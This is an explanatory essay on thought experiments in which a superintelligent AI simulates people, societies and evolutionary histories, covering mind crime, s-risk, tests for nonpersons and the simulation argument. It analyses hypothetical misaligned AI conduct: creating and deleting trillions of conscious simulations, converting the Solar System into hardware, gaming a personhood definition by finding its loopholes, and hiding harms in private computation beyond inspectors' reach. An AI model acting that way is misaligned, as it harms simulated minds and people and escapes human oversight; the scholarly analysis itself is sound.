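# Simulated societies and evolutionary histories as experiments run by a superintelligent AI

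## What these experiments are and what they presuppose

An AI that wanted to know how often intelligence evolves could simulate a young planet with simple organisms, let natural selection run for a few billion simulated years, and check whether intelligence evolved. It would learn little from one run. But it could repeat the simulation ten thousand times, with a different chemistry and climate each time, and use the frequency with which intelligence evolved to estimate how many alien civilizations to expect.

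Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several experiments in which a superintelligence simulates individuals, societies, the whole of human history or the evolution of life. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023) uses "simulation" to mean a system that someone designs and creates to model another process. The AI runs a simulation to get a result that serves some further goal, and places no value on the simulated world itself. It can delete that world once it has its answer. The moral question is whether the simulated creatures are conscious during the run and whether they suffer.

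The few main texts are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Carl Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Lukas Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), and Kaj Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017).

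### What the runs would be for

Between them, these works and Saad's report suggest five uses:

- To predict people, an AI could build simulated humans, study their psychology and then destroy them, an example from Bostrom's book that appears in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of one chapter.
- To study history, it could run an ancestor simulation, which reproduces the mental life of a civilization's forebears, or try many variations of a period, as in Saad's suggestion of replaying the 21st century to see how often nuclear war breaks out.
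- To produce intelligence, it could re-run evolution with genetic algorithms, programs that copy, vary and select candidate designs, an approach whose cost Shulman and Bostrom estimate.
- To learn how common aliens are and what they are likely to value, it could, in Gloor's version, simulate many runs of Darwinian evolution on planet-sized supercomputers.
- To plan for conflict, it could play out large numbers of hypothetical battles in fine detail before choosing a move, a possibility that Tomasik describes.

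The third use needs adjusting, because Shulman and Bostrom were asking whether human engineers could reach human-level AI by evolving it. A superintelligence would already be past that point, and would more plausibly be interested in kinds of mind it has not met. Tomasik imagines something close to this when he writes of scientists simulating "organisms-that-might-have-been".

Sotala and Gloor mention another reason to create simulated minds, which is to blackmail some other agent by mistreating the minds or threatening to. This is not an experiment, because the blackmailer wants the suffering, or at least a believable threat of it. Someone running an experiment is after data, and would lose nothing by removing the suffering if the data came out the same.

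The same few experiments turn up in paper after paper, but this is weak evidence that a real superintelligence would want to run them, because the proposals come from a small circle of people who read one another. Sotala and Gloor's pages on the subject reprint material from Gloor's report, which cites Bostrom's book. In *Mindcrime*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that nobody outside two institutes ever talks about the problem. Bostrom also allowed that ancestor simulations might have negligible scientific value to a civilization so far ahead of ours.

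### Fidelity and the two units of cost

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the workings of what it models, and it greatly affects how much computation the simulation needs. Shulman and Bostrom give figures for a single neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per second of simulated time, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1,200,000. A model that divides the cell into many compartments takes a thousand to ten thousand times as many operations as the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Models that treat groups of neurons as a unit can need a hundred to a thousand times less computation per neuron than the very simple model. The most demanding models therefore need about ten billion times as much computation per neuron as the least demanding.

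A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the word is also used for a total number of operations. FLOPS is a rate, operations per second. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron that runs in real time at 1.2 million FLOPS uses 72 million FLOP in a minute. A computer a thousand times slower would need about 17 hours to do the same 72 million operations. The AI can use the total to work out how much simulated time its resources allow, and the rate to work out how long it will have to wait. The two are easy to confuse when the numbers are large. Bostrom's estimate for the mental history of humankind, 10^33 to 10^36 operations, is a total, while his figure for a computer with the mass of a large planet, 10^42 operations per second, is a rate.

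Fidelity also affects whether a simulation contains anyone who could be harmed, but knowing what the AI needs from the simulation does not settle whether it does. A simulation may be accurate enough to answer the AI's question and still be far too crude to contain a mind, or it may contain minds that were not needed to answer the question. Saad points out that a simulation of nuclear winter could help people prepare to recover from one whether or not it has conscious inhabitants.

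### Mind crime and s-risk

Mind crime is Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside a computer's own processing, when that processing contains minds that are mistreated. An AI with no access to the outside world could still commit it. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, distinguish mind crime from other AI risks because the catastrophe can happen without changing anything outside the computer. That would make it hard to police, and *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that regulators may need to monitor and restrict harms that occur wholly within an AI's private thought.

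Arbital lists four routes to mind crime, of which only the first two resemble experiments on a simulated population. An AI might model humans in so much detail that the models are people, or do the same with alien civilizations. It might also build conscious components into itself because they are efficient, or imagine future versions of itself in enough detail that they are conscious.

Sotala and Gloor use "s-risk", short for suffering risk, to mean a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. That includes the suffering of animals over hundreds of millions of years. A single simulated person in agony would be a victim of mind crime, but that suffering would be far too small to count as an s-risk. Yudkowsky thinks mind crime could be a disaster larger than all human tragedy to date, but even that might be too small. In a large enough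 simulated population, the suffering would reach the required scale even if only a small fraction of the lives were miserable.

### Whether a simulated brain has experiences

All of this assumes that a computer can run a conscious mind. The usual reason for thinking so is substrate-independence, the thesis that a computer carrying out the right processes would be conscious, whatever it is made of.

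Bostrom needs only a weak form of the thesis, that a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious. He does not claim that this is a necessary truth. He assumes that replicating the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses (the junctions between neurons), would be enough for consciousness. He does not claim that human-like behaviour would be enough, even if it passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

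Brains also depend on neurotransmitters, growth factors and other chemicals smaller than a synapse. Bostrom grants that these matter to thought and learning, but holds that they affect experience only through their direct or indirect influence on computation. If, for example, experience cannot differ unless synaptic discharges also differ, a simulation needs no detail finer than the synapse.

Bostrom took the thesis as given. Twenty years later, Bostrom and Shulman stated it without qualification in a list of propositions they put forward "very tentatively". They added that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious.

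The weak form gives only a narrow sufficient condition for consciousness. It applies to a simulated human whose brain the AI has copied synapse by synapse, and the same reasoning extends fairly naturally to an animal brain copied in the same way. It leaves open whether a coarser model of a person, or an evolved digital creature with nothing like a brain, is conscious. Those cases require a stronger claim, such as Bostrom and Shulman's further proposition that some AIs with architectures quite different from biological brains could also be conscious.

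*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, separates three claims on which its underlying philosophy, computational functionalism, depends. The brain's relevant dynamics must be computable in principle, the computation must be feasible on hardware that someone could physically build, and the simulation must preserve whatever organization mental states require. Planet-sized computers would help with the second claim but not the third, which is the most debated.

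The main rival view is that computation alone does not produce consciousness, however exact the simulation. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that symbolic computation is not an intrinsic physical process. Physical states are continuous, and a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1 only under a description that sorts those states into a finite set of symbols. Lerchner holds that only an agent who already has experiences can do this sorting, so computation presupposes experience and cannot be its source. Lerchner allows that a machine might be conscious because of its specific physical make-up, though never because of its program, so the view does not restrict consciousness to living things.

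Other opponents reach a similar verdict for different reasons. Biological naturalists hold that only the right kind of biological system can be conscious, so computer chips never will be. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), this position has been gaining ground on computational functionalism, the dominant framework of recent decades. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a physical system's causal structure, and *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) explains that its proponents hold that computers of standard design lack the required structure.

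Part of the recent swing against functionalism does not affect Bostrom's version. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* attributes the loss of confidence to AI systems that arguably pass the Turing test without being conscious. But Bostrom's weak thesis does not depend on behaviour being sufficient for consciousness, so it is compatible with a fluent chatbot that has no inner life. The physical objections are more serious because they apply even to a perfect synapse-level copy of a brain running on ordinary chips.

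A familiar objection to the idea that simulated beings could be conscious is that a simulation of photosynthesis makes no glucose. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) explains that the graphics chip running the simulation does not share the chemical organization of a chloroplast. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add, and the parties disagree about whether consciousness is more like making glucose or more like adding. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) concedes that a static description of a brain is not conscious, and neither is a film of one. It argues that what matters is whether the running system has the same internal causal organization as the brain, including how its parts would respond if something interfered with them. If it does, a difference in material is not by itself a reason to deny that it is conscious.

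No experiment has yet shown which of these positions is correct, and every claim about suffering in the proposed experiments depends on substrate-independence, at least in the weak form. If the rival view is correct, a superintelligence could run the same simulations on ordinary computers and get the same answers without anyone inside them feeling anything.

Saad gives rough probabilities for what he calls large-scale social simulations, which model at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. Barring catastrophe or strict regulation, he puts the chance that people or their successors will run thousands of these within a century above 90%. If technological progress continues, he gives about a 60% chance that versions with conscious minds will become feasible in that time. If they become feasible, he sees about a 25% chance that nobody runs them on a large scale, and more than half of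 that comes from cases where humans lose control to artificial agents that choose not to run them. Together, the last two estimates imply about a 45% chance of conscious simulations in large numbers. These are one philosopher's judgements, and he mostly has in mind simulations that humans would set up.

### A separate question: whether we live in a simulation

Bostrom's 2003 paper is best known for a different argument, about our own situation. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach technological maturity, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N_I the average number that an interested civilization runs. The share of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

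f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Because N_I would be enormous, f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to 0. So either almost no civilizations mature, or almost no mature ones want to run ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in one. Bostrom applies this result to us through a principle of indifference: if a fraction x of people with such experiences live in simulations, and you have no evidence about which group you are in, your confidence that you are in a simulation should be x.

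A superintelligence's experiments require only two premises of the simulation argument, substrate-independence and very large computers. A simulated population could suffer even if we are certainly not simulated ourselves, and even if only one AI ever ran such a simulation. Arbital's article makes the same distinction for a model of a single human. An efficient model need not have experiences indistinguishable from those of the person it represents. The harm depends on whether the model is a person at all, not on whether it is the same person as the original.

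## Simulated people used to study human behaviour

Bostrom's best-known example of mind crime is in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, "Is the Default Outcome Doom?" He imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations of human minds to understand psychology and sociology better. The AI puts them in simulated environments, exposes them to various stimuli and studies their reactions. Once it has nothing more to learn from them, it might destroy them, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment.

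Bostrom thinks that whether it is wrong to create conscious simulations would depend on the conditions they lived in, and especially on how good or bad their experiences were. If the simulated people matter morally as much as ordinary humans, destroying them might be equivalent to genocide, with far more victims than any genocide in history. But an AI could delete a trillion contented people without causing any suffering, so we cannot infer how much suffering the experiment contains from the number of simulations the AI destroys.

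### Its place among the malignant failures

Bostrom lists the example among his "malignant failure modes", which are ways a superintelligence project could fail that involve an existential catastrophe. By existential catastrophe, he means an outcome that leaves the future mostly empty of anything of value. A malignant failure removes the chance to try again. It also requires a good deal of success beforehand, since a weak system that malfunctions can do only limited damage.

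Bostrom describes two other malignant failures in the same chapter. In perverse instantiation, the AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its programmers never intended. For example, an AI told to make people smile paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. In infrastructure profusion, the AI converts much of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal. For example, an AI told to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, turns the Solar System, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

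Mind crime most resembles infrastructure profusion, because in both the harm is a side effect of something the AI does for instrumental reasons. In mind crime, however, the victims are inside the computer. Bostrom gives it a separate name because people do not normally think that anything inside a computer matters morally except through its effects outside, so they could easily overlook it.

Mind crime is an awkward fit for Bostrom's list. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* noted that it does not stop actual humans from getting on with their lives, and that it could easily happen twice. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, ranked it as less important than the other two. The commenter seems right about the definition, at least for an AI that runs the experiment and otherwise leaves humanity alone. But Bostrom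 says mind crime is a failure especially for a project that cares about morality, and such a project could fail badly by its own standards without ending human history.

Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* asked how long the AI would keep running harmful simulations. An AI with good values might run them while it was immature and stop once it understood what it was doing, so the harm would be large but limited. An AI whose values permitted the practice could continue for as long as it existed, and the total harm would depend on how much of its resources it used for simulations and how unpleasant they were on average.

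### Why prediction might require simulated people

Bostrom says what the AI would learn from its simulations but doesn't explain why they would need to be so detailed. Yudkowsky's pages on Arbital do, starting with the example of an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the aeroplane's shape, mass and engine power. A model good enough for engineers has to include the flow of air over the wings and the forces on the fan blades. As the predictions improve, the computation increasingly resembles a detailed simulation of the aeroplane in flight.

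A person's behaviour depends on what they believe, want and feel, so an AI's model of a person may need parts that work somewhat like the person's mind if it is to be very accurate. If the resemblance is close enough, the model may be conscious. This could happen even when the AI isn't studying psychology. Yudkowsky's example is reading the directions on a toaster oven, which requires working out what the writer was trying to communicate.

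The AI does not know exactly what state Fred is in, so it may consider thousands or millions of hypotheses about him. If he might be unhappy, some of these will describe an unhappy Fred. When new evidence rules a hypothesis out, the AI stops running it. If the hypothesis was a conscious program, Yudkowsky regards stopping and erasing it as murder. The AI can run many models of each real person, so the number of models is not limited by the size of the human population.

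Arbital mentions two methods that predict by running many candidates. Solomonoff induction is an idealized one. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and lets them all vote on what comes next. If x is the data so far, its total weight is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over every program p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next symbol is b is M(xb) / M(x), where xb is the data with b added. A program that is ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. No real computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output. But if the data record a person's behaviour, some of the programs that fit will presumably do so by computing a mind like that person's.

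Engineers use particle filters for tasks such as finding a robot's position in a building. The filter starts with perhaps 1,000 guesses, called particles. When the robot moves, the filter moves every guess in the same way, with a little random error. It then compares each guess with the robot's sensor readings, drops the poor guesses and copies the good ones. After a few rounds, most of the guesses cluster around the true position. If an AI used the same method to track a person's state of mind, each particle would be a model of one version of that person, and every round would delete some versions and duplicate others.

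### A city of a million people

Suppose an AI is forecasting how a city of one million people would respond to a new road toll. It does not know each resident's exact finances, habits and temper, so it makes 1,000 variants of each resident. It arranges them into 1,000 versions of the city, so that simulated neighbours can influence one another. This takes one billion models of people. Comparing ten possible tolls takes ten billion, more than the number of people alive.

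If every run covers a simulated year and every model is conscious throughout, the AI has created ten billion years of experience to set a toll. If one variant in a hundred is miserable, 100 million of those years are miserable. A particle filter that replaced half the variants each simulated week would end five billion runs each time. The replacements start as exact copies of other variants, but they may still count in full. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one.

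An AI that only wanted to know what share of residents would stop driving would have little reason to run a very large number of models. If the models are independent of one another, the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.5/√n, where n is the number of models. That is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 models and about 0.0016 percentage points with a billion. Running a million times as many models makes the estimate only a thousand times as precise, and it would not correct an error that all the models shared. The extra models would be more useful if the AI wanted to manipulate particular residents, or to estimate the chance of a riot that depended on what a few residents did.

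Arbital concedes that brute-force simulation may be unnecessary. An AI advanced enough to model human intelligence in detail could probably also work with a probability distribution over a person's possible states without simulating any specific person, just as one can calculate the odds for a pair of dice without rolling them. Social scientists already use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, which takes much less computation than simulating a brain. Yudkowsky replies that an efficient, averaged model might still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious, depending on how much detail a mind requires.

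Yudkowsky also argues that with infinite computing power, the most accurate models of humans would almost certainly involve simulating many versions of them, and that nobody knows how close a superintelligence would come to this limit. The argument is weaker for a real AI, because its computing power would be finite, however large, and the operations used to simulate people could be used for something else. Simulated people are still a real possibility for an AI that needs very accurate predictions about individuals, but the argument does not show that they would be the usual way to forecast what a population will do.

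### Testing for programs that are not people

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed a nonperson predicate, a test that an AI would apply to a program before running it. The test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It can return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could have several such tests and run a program if any one of them cleared it. He hoped that a quick test would clear most of the models an AI needs, leaving the more specific tests for models of people.

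Such a test does not need a complete theory of consciousness, because it only has to identify some things that are not conscious. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* notes that a test that cleared only rocks would qualify. But a useful test must clear programs that predict humans well, and these are the programs most likely to be people.

To show that the simulated people are not conscious, the designers would have to know at least one thing that every conscious program must have. The answer depends on who is right in the disagreements about consciousness described earlier. If computation alone can never produce experience, the designers can rule out consciousness in every program that runs on an ordinary computer. If computation alone can produce experience, they need to know which computations do.

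The test also cannot show that a whole category of programs is safe based on its subject. Arbital's example is that even a simulation of gravity in a solar system could contain a person, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could in principle act as a computer that runs one. The same problem arises with any Turing-complete class of programs, meaning one that can express every possible computation.

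Another difficulty is that if the test blocks the most obvious way of modelling humans, the AI will look for the next most accurate way the test allows. Yudkowsky thinks this is unusually likely to be a loophole, such as a supposed model of gravity that encodes a human.

Bogdan Butnaru, a commenter on Arbital, adds that the test is itself a program. If it runs another program and asks whether that program feels conscious, any harm has already happened by the time the result arrives. Even a test that only analyses the program might create a person, and nobody can use the test to check itself without first running it. This problem is serious for a complicated test but less so for a simple one, such as a test that clears any program below a certain size. That test would be safe if Bostrom and Shulman are right that significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity, but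 very accurate models of humans would probably be too large to pass it.

Phil Goetz, another commenter on Arbital, complains that Yudkowsky switches between "sapient", which means intelligent, and "sentient", which covers at least all mammals. The difference matters because a simulation of a mouse in pain could pass a test that checks only for persons.

Without a reliable test for consciousness, people could create conscious simulations by accident, running them on a large scale without believing that there are minds inside. Saad puts the chance of this at about 40%, assuming that large social simulations with conscious minds become feasible.

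### Christiano and Yudkowsky on learning to avoid it

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that relying on the AI to work out which programs are people would be self-defeating. If you ask an AI what humans would say about personhood after thinking for a thousand years, the obvious way for it to find out is to simulate humans thinking about it. Those simulated humans might themselves be people, so you would need to know which programs are people before you could safely ask.

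The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in the article's comments. He proposed that a sufficiently sophisticated AI should have preferences about its own thinking, just as it has preferences about its actions. If its goal were to do whatever an idealized Yudkowsky would approve of after a thousand years of thought, it would soon realize that this Yudkowsky would object to being simulated for a thousand years. Christiano thought that even a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky's views would be enough for the AI to avoid the worst cases, or at least to know that it should ask a human first. He added that an AI that could overpower humanity but could not reason like this would be catastrophic for other reasons.

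Yudkowsky worried that the AI's definition of a person would have gaps. It might cover most of the programs that humans would count as people if they had unlimited time to think, but miss a few. When the AI then looked for the best model of a human that the definition didn't count as a person, it would be unusually likely to choose one of those few, which might even be an ordinary conscious program in disguise. A much better definition would close the gaps, but Yudkowsky argued that the AI could not get one without simulating people or predicting what such simulations would show.

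Christiano answered that the AI can consider why it is running a program as well as what the program contains. If the purpose is to predict a person, that is already a warning. The AI can avoid doubtful cases or ask about them, provided this does not take too many extra resources. In his view, the AI would also choose what to think the same way it chooses what to do, using its best understanding of what it ought to do. He rejected the idea that it would first find the best model and then check whether that model is allowed.

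Yudkowsky agreed that an AI should think the thoughts it ought to think, but asked how it would learn which thoughts those were. Even if he recorded hours of explanation in English, an AI that did not simulate people might still be confused about how to apply it to computer programs. He asked Christiano which abilities the AI would develop, and in what order, without committing a lot of mind crime.

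Christiano asked Yudkowsky to imagine the first AI that could predict Yudkowsky's answers to questions about whether a given computation might be mind crime. The AI would have to clear most useful computations and flag every actual case of mind crime as a possible one. Christiano argued that if building this AI did no serious moral harm, there was no circularity. Yudkowsky replied that the task sounded nearly as hard as building a fully friendly AI, and that learning it from examples "might easily involve simulating trillions of Eliezer-models". He thought they disagreed because they had different intuitions about how well AI could learn to answer deep philosophical questions this way.

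Christiano argues convincingly that an AI with even a rough understanding of human morality would recognize trillions of faithful human simulations in a laboratory as a likely atrocity. He does not show that this understanding would be enough to recognize a compressed or disguised model. Yudkowsky is right that a search for the best permitted model will tend to find the gaps in a definition. But this applies most strongly to an AI that treats the definition as an obstacle, and Christiano was describing one that wants to avoid harming anyone.

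Yudkowsky does not show that an AI must simulate people to learn what counts as mind crime, and language models have since made the claim less plausible. They learn from text to give reasonable answers about what a particular philosopher would say, and the computation behind one answer is far too small to contain trillions of detailed human models. Reasonable answers still fall well short of Christiano's requirement that the AI flag every case.

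Both were discussing an AI whose builders had succeeded in making it care about mind crime. A superintelligence that was indifferent to its simulated subjects could recognize that they were people and run the experiment anyway. Someone else would then have to stop it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search private computers, report whether a crime was taking place and discard its other memories of the visit. The inspector would need a way to tell which programs were people, and enough access to a superintelligence's hardware to search it.

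## Replaying human history

To study how societies develop over centuries, an AI could run ancestor simulations, in which a whole population lives through some period of the past, then change the starting conditions and run the period again. It could not learn about such long-term development from even a perfect forecast of how today's residents would react to a road toll. The usual estimate of the computing power these simulations would need comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper.

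### The cost of one replay

Bostrom assumes that nearly all the computation would go into simulating brains. He multiplies the number of people who have ever lived by the length of a life and by the number of operations a brain needs each second:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

He gives the answer as 10^33 to 10^36 operations. But the first three numbers multiply to 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life, so the total should be 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, which is fifteen times higher. He also writes that a planetary computer, at 10^42 operations per second, could simulate the mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its power for one second. At the top of the corrected range, it would need 15 millionths.

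The slip doesn't harm Bostrom's argument, because he allows for errors of several orders of magnitude. An AI with a fixed amount of computation would get a fifteenth as many replays as he implies, but that difference is small next to the thousandfold uncertainty in how much computation simulating a brain requires. He scales up his low estimate of 10^14 operations per second from the retina, where researchers have reproduced the function of a small piece of nervous tissue on a computer. He bases his high estimate on the number of synapses and how often they fire. For a brain with about 100 billion neurons, his estimates work out to between 1,000 and a million operations per second for each neuron, roughly the range from the very simple neuron model to the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

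If an accurate replay needed models that divide each neuron into many compartments, the number of operations could rise to about 2 × 10^41, which a planetary computer would still finish in a fifth of a second.

Bostrom thinks simulating people's surroundings would take little extra computing power, provided the simulation fills in microscopic detail only when somebody looks. He makes an exception for simulated computers, which have to give correct answers and may therefore need a continuous model of every logic element. As people build more and faster computers, simulating these machines could eventually take more computing power than simulating the people, a problem that a replay of the fourteenth century would avoid.

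### What ten thousand replays could teach

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020), the philosopher Preston Greene treats the study of counterfactual history as a main reason to run ancestor simulations. Historians want to know what would have happened under different conditions, but they have only one history to study. Greene points out that a single simulation would not help them much either, because finding out what caused the First World War would require running a very large number of simulations with different starting conditions and looking for trends. One simulation would be enough only for someone who wanted to experience the war as entertainment.

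Suppose an AI is estimating how likely the industrial revolution was. It simulates 10,000 versions of the world from 1500 to 1900 that differ in small ways, such as the weather and which children survive. If 3,000 industrialize, the AI can estimate the chance at 30%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. It then runs another 10,000 in which Britain's coal lies too deep to mine. If only 1,200 of these industrialize, accessible coal made a large difference.

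A hundred runs would have been enough to show that industrialization was not a fluke, since the standard error would be about five percentage points. The AI would need thousands of runs only to study rare outcomes. An outcome that occurs in one of every thousand histories would appear about ten times in 10,000 runs, and probably not at all in a hundred.

If the population averages 800 million, each run contains 320 billion years of human life, and the first batch of 10,000 contains 3.2 quadrillion. By Bostrom's figures, humans have lived about 5 trillion years in total so far. The AI would therefore create about 640 times that much human life to answer one question about economic history. Using Bostrom's highest estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, a planetary computer could run the whole batch in about a hundredth of a second.

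The answer might still be wrong, because nobody recorded the contents of every brain in 1500. The AI would have to invent starting worlds that fit the surviving documents, and the 30% would apply to those invented worlds.

Removing the suffering from a replay of history would usually change the data, because hunger and fear are among the reasons people migrate, revolt and invent things. Greene describes a "relevance problem" for any large intervention in a simulated world. If the simulators alter the laws of physics or the inhabitants' psychology, the run may no longer bear on the question they were studying. Bostrom mentions that simulators could skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the missing time, but this would not help an AI that needed to know how people behave while they are starving.

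The AI could avoid the problem if unconscious models behaved as people do. In 2003 Bostrom thought it was not obvious that anything could behave indistinguishably from a human and lack experience. But a history experiment doesn't require models that a careful observer would mistake for humans. A commenter on Katja Grace's post *are we so good to simulate*, on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that since chatbots can already pass the Turing test, a simulator could use simplified minds for everyone except a few pivotal people without changing the main course of history. This seems plausible for industrialization, which depends largely on prices, wages and the spread of techniques. It is less plausible for the outbreak of a war that depended on the moods of a few ministers, though even then only the ministers would need detailed minds.

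### Why a superintelligence would bother

Greene bases his case for expecting such experiments on what human researchers want now. He calls simulations with adjustable starting conditions "the holy grail" for many kinds of research. Curious descendants of ours would plausibly run them, but a superintelligence might not share their curiosity.

An AI might not replay human history even though doing so would use few of its resources. Grace objects that an agent with finite resources could do astronomically many things that each use extremely little, and will do only a few of them. An AI would therefore need a reason to prefer replaying history to everything else it could do in the same hundredth of a second.

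Saad suggests that researchers could use simulated societies to identify technologies that tend to destroy the civilizations that invent them, before inventing those technologies themselves. He also suggests using simulations to see how often climate catastrophes lead to wars or pandemics. Both uses are valuable to a civilization that is still vulnerable, but an AI that had already secured its position and worked out most of the technology would gain less from them.

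A commenter on Grace's post suggested that a civilization with plenty of computing power but little talent for philosophy might simulate one that was good at it and copy the results. Another replied that simulating a philosopher would be safer. The first answered that philosophical progress may require a whole civilization, and that people trying to solve problems for themselves would have less reason to deceive whoever was watching. But a superintelligence would presumably already be better at philosophy than the people it simulated.

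A better motive for replaying history is to learn about other superintelligences. *Our Reality* is a post that imagines our world as a simulation run by an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It suggests that the AI replays civilizations to estimate what rivals it will meet. The AI would then want a wide variety of histories and have no special interest in reproducing ours accurately.

### The option that almost nobody runs them

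One of the three options in Bostrom's simulation argument is that almost no mature civilization is interested in running ancestor simulations. In his formula, this means that f_I, the interested fraction, must be very close to zero. Suppose one civilization in ten matures and each interested one runs a million ancestor simulations. For simulated people to make up less than 1% of everyone with experiences like ours, no more than about one mature civilization in ten million could be interested.

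Bostrom counts a civilization as interested in the simulations even if only some of its members want to run them and have the resources to do so. So the option that almost no civilization is interested requires that, in almost every civilization, practically nobody has both the desire and the resources, or that laws reliably stop those who do.

He considers whether all advanced civilizations might come to see ancestor simulations as wrong because of the suffering inside them. He doubts this, because it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral, and most people think it is very good that ours exists. Even if every civilization agreed, each would also need a social structure that could enforce a ban, because a single wealthy dissenter could run more simulated lives than there had ever been real ones. Saad puts the chance that humans universally enforce a ban at about 5%, assuming that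 large social simulations with conscious minds become feasible.

The enforcement problem largely disappears if one superintelligence controls all the large computers. If it decides against ancestor simulations, nobody else can run them. Saad gives this kind of outcome about a 15% chance. But nobody could stop the AI from running them itself. Whether the simulations happen then depends on the AI's goals, and the moral progress of the civilization that built it matters only if that progress shaped those goals.

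### The risk of being switched off

Greene offers a reason not to run ancestor simulations that would apply even to an agent with no moral scruples. A computer that simulates a civilization also has to perform all of that civilization's computations. If the simulated people start their own ancestor simulations, and the people inside those do the same, the demand on the original computer keeps growing. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) gives an example in which a simulated 23rd century runs thousands of 22nd centuries, and each of these runs thousands of 21st centuries. The first simulation could then contain millions of copies of our own period. The nesting would stop at about our time, because we cannot yet run such simulations.

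When an ordinary program gets stuck in a loop or uses up a computer's resources, the operator usually shuts it down. Greene thinks simulators might shut down a simulated world for the same reasons. They could instead sabotage the world's computers or take away its inhabitants' desire to build them, but either intervention would create the relevance problem again.

Bostrom and Greene also hold that a civilization about to switch on its own ancestor simulations should conclude that it is probably in one, because it would have strong evidence that civilizations survive long enough to run such simulations and want to run them. If it is in one, it may be about to trigger its own deletion. It cannot escape this risk by programming its simulations to end before they start simulations of their own, because taking that precaution would suggest that its own simulators had done the same.

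Greene works through a simplified case. Margaret, a computer scientist, has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past. Any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program ends at once. Greene assigns a value of 1 to running it if she is real, −1 to running it if she is simulated, and 0 to leaving it alone. If p is the probability that she is real, given that she runs the program, then the expected value of running it is

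p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Her simulated copies have the same reasons as she does, so if she decides to run the program, they probably do too. There are millions of them, so p is tiny and the expected value is close to −1. Under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what is likely to be true if you perform it, she should therefore not run the program. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would cause, and some of its defenders would say that it gives no stable recommendation here. Her confidence that running the program would kill her should rise and fall with her confidence that she will run it.

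We would be less certain than Margaret that nesting leads to deletion, but Greene argues that we would also have more to lose. If the end of our world were a thousand times as bad as the results were good, the experiment would be worth running only if the risk were below about 0.1%. Greene compares the experiment to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. He thinks that if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance of a giant implosion, only extreme rewards could have justified continuing.

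*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* uses Greene's warning as evidence for the option that almost nobody runs ancestor simulations. Any civilization that cannot rule out being simulated has the same reason not to run them, and can act on it without others' cooperation. Finding an enormous supply of computing power would not reassure such a civilization, because that supply might be simulated too. The paper adds that a civilization could probably get the same intelligence benefits from simulations that need less computing power, with shorter histories and no conscious beings.

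Greene makes a related argument against physics experiments that test whether we live in a simulation, such as a proposed search for traces of an underlying grid in high-energy cosmic rays. He argues that a positive result would make our history diverge from that of any real civilization and could spoil the data. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) agrees that we should probably not carry out a decisive test if one existed, but he doubts that anyone could design one, because the simulators could fake the result. He sees no such danger in philosophical arguments about simulation, since real and simulated civilizations would both produce them.

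### Replies to Greene

Critics of the argument against testing whether we are simulated doubt that a positive result would change history very much. People would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and the climate, and many already believe that someone created the world. A faulty experiment could also convince a real civilization that it was simulated, so simulators might want to know what happens after such a result. The simulators may also suspect that they are simulated themselves. If there are two levels of simulation and we are equally likely to be on either, there is a 50% chance that our simulators are simulated too. They might then be especially interested in worlds that discover they are simulated, and might even delete those that don't, in which case avoiding the experiments would not be the safer choice.

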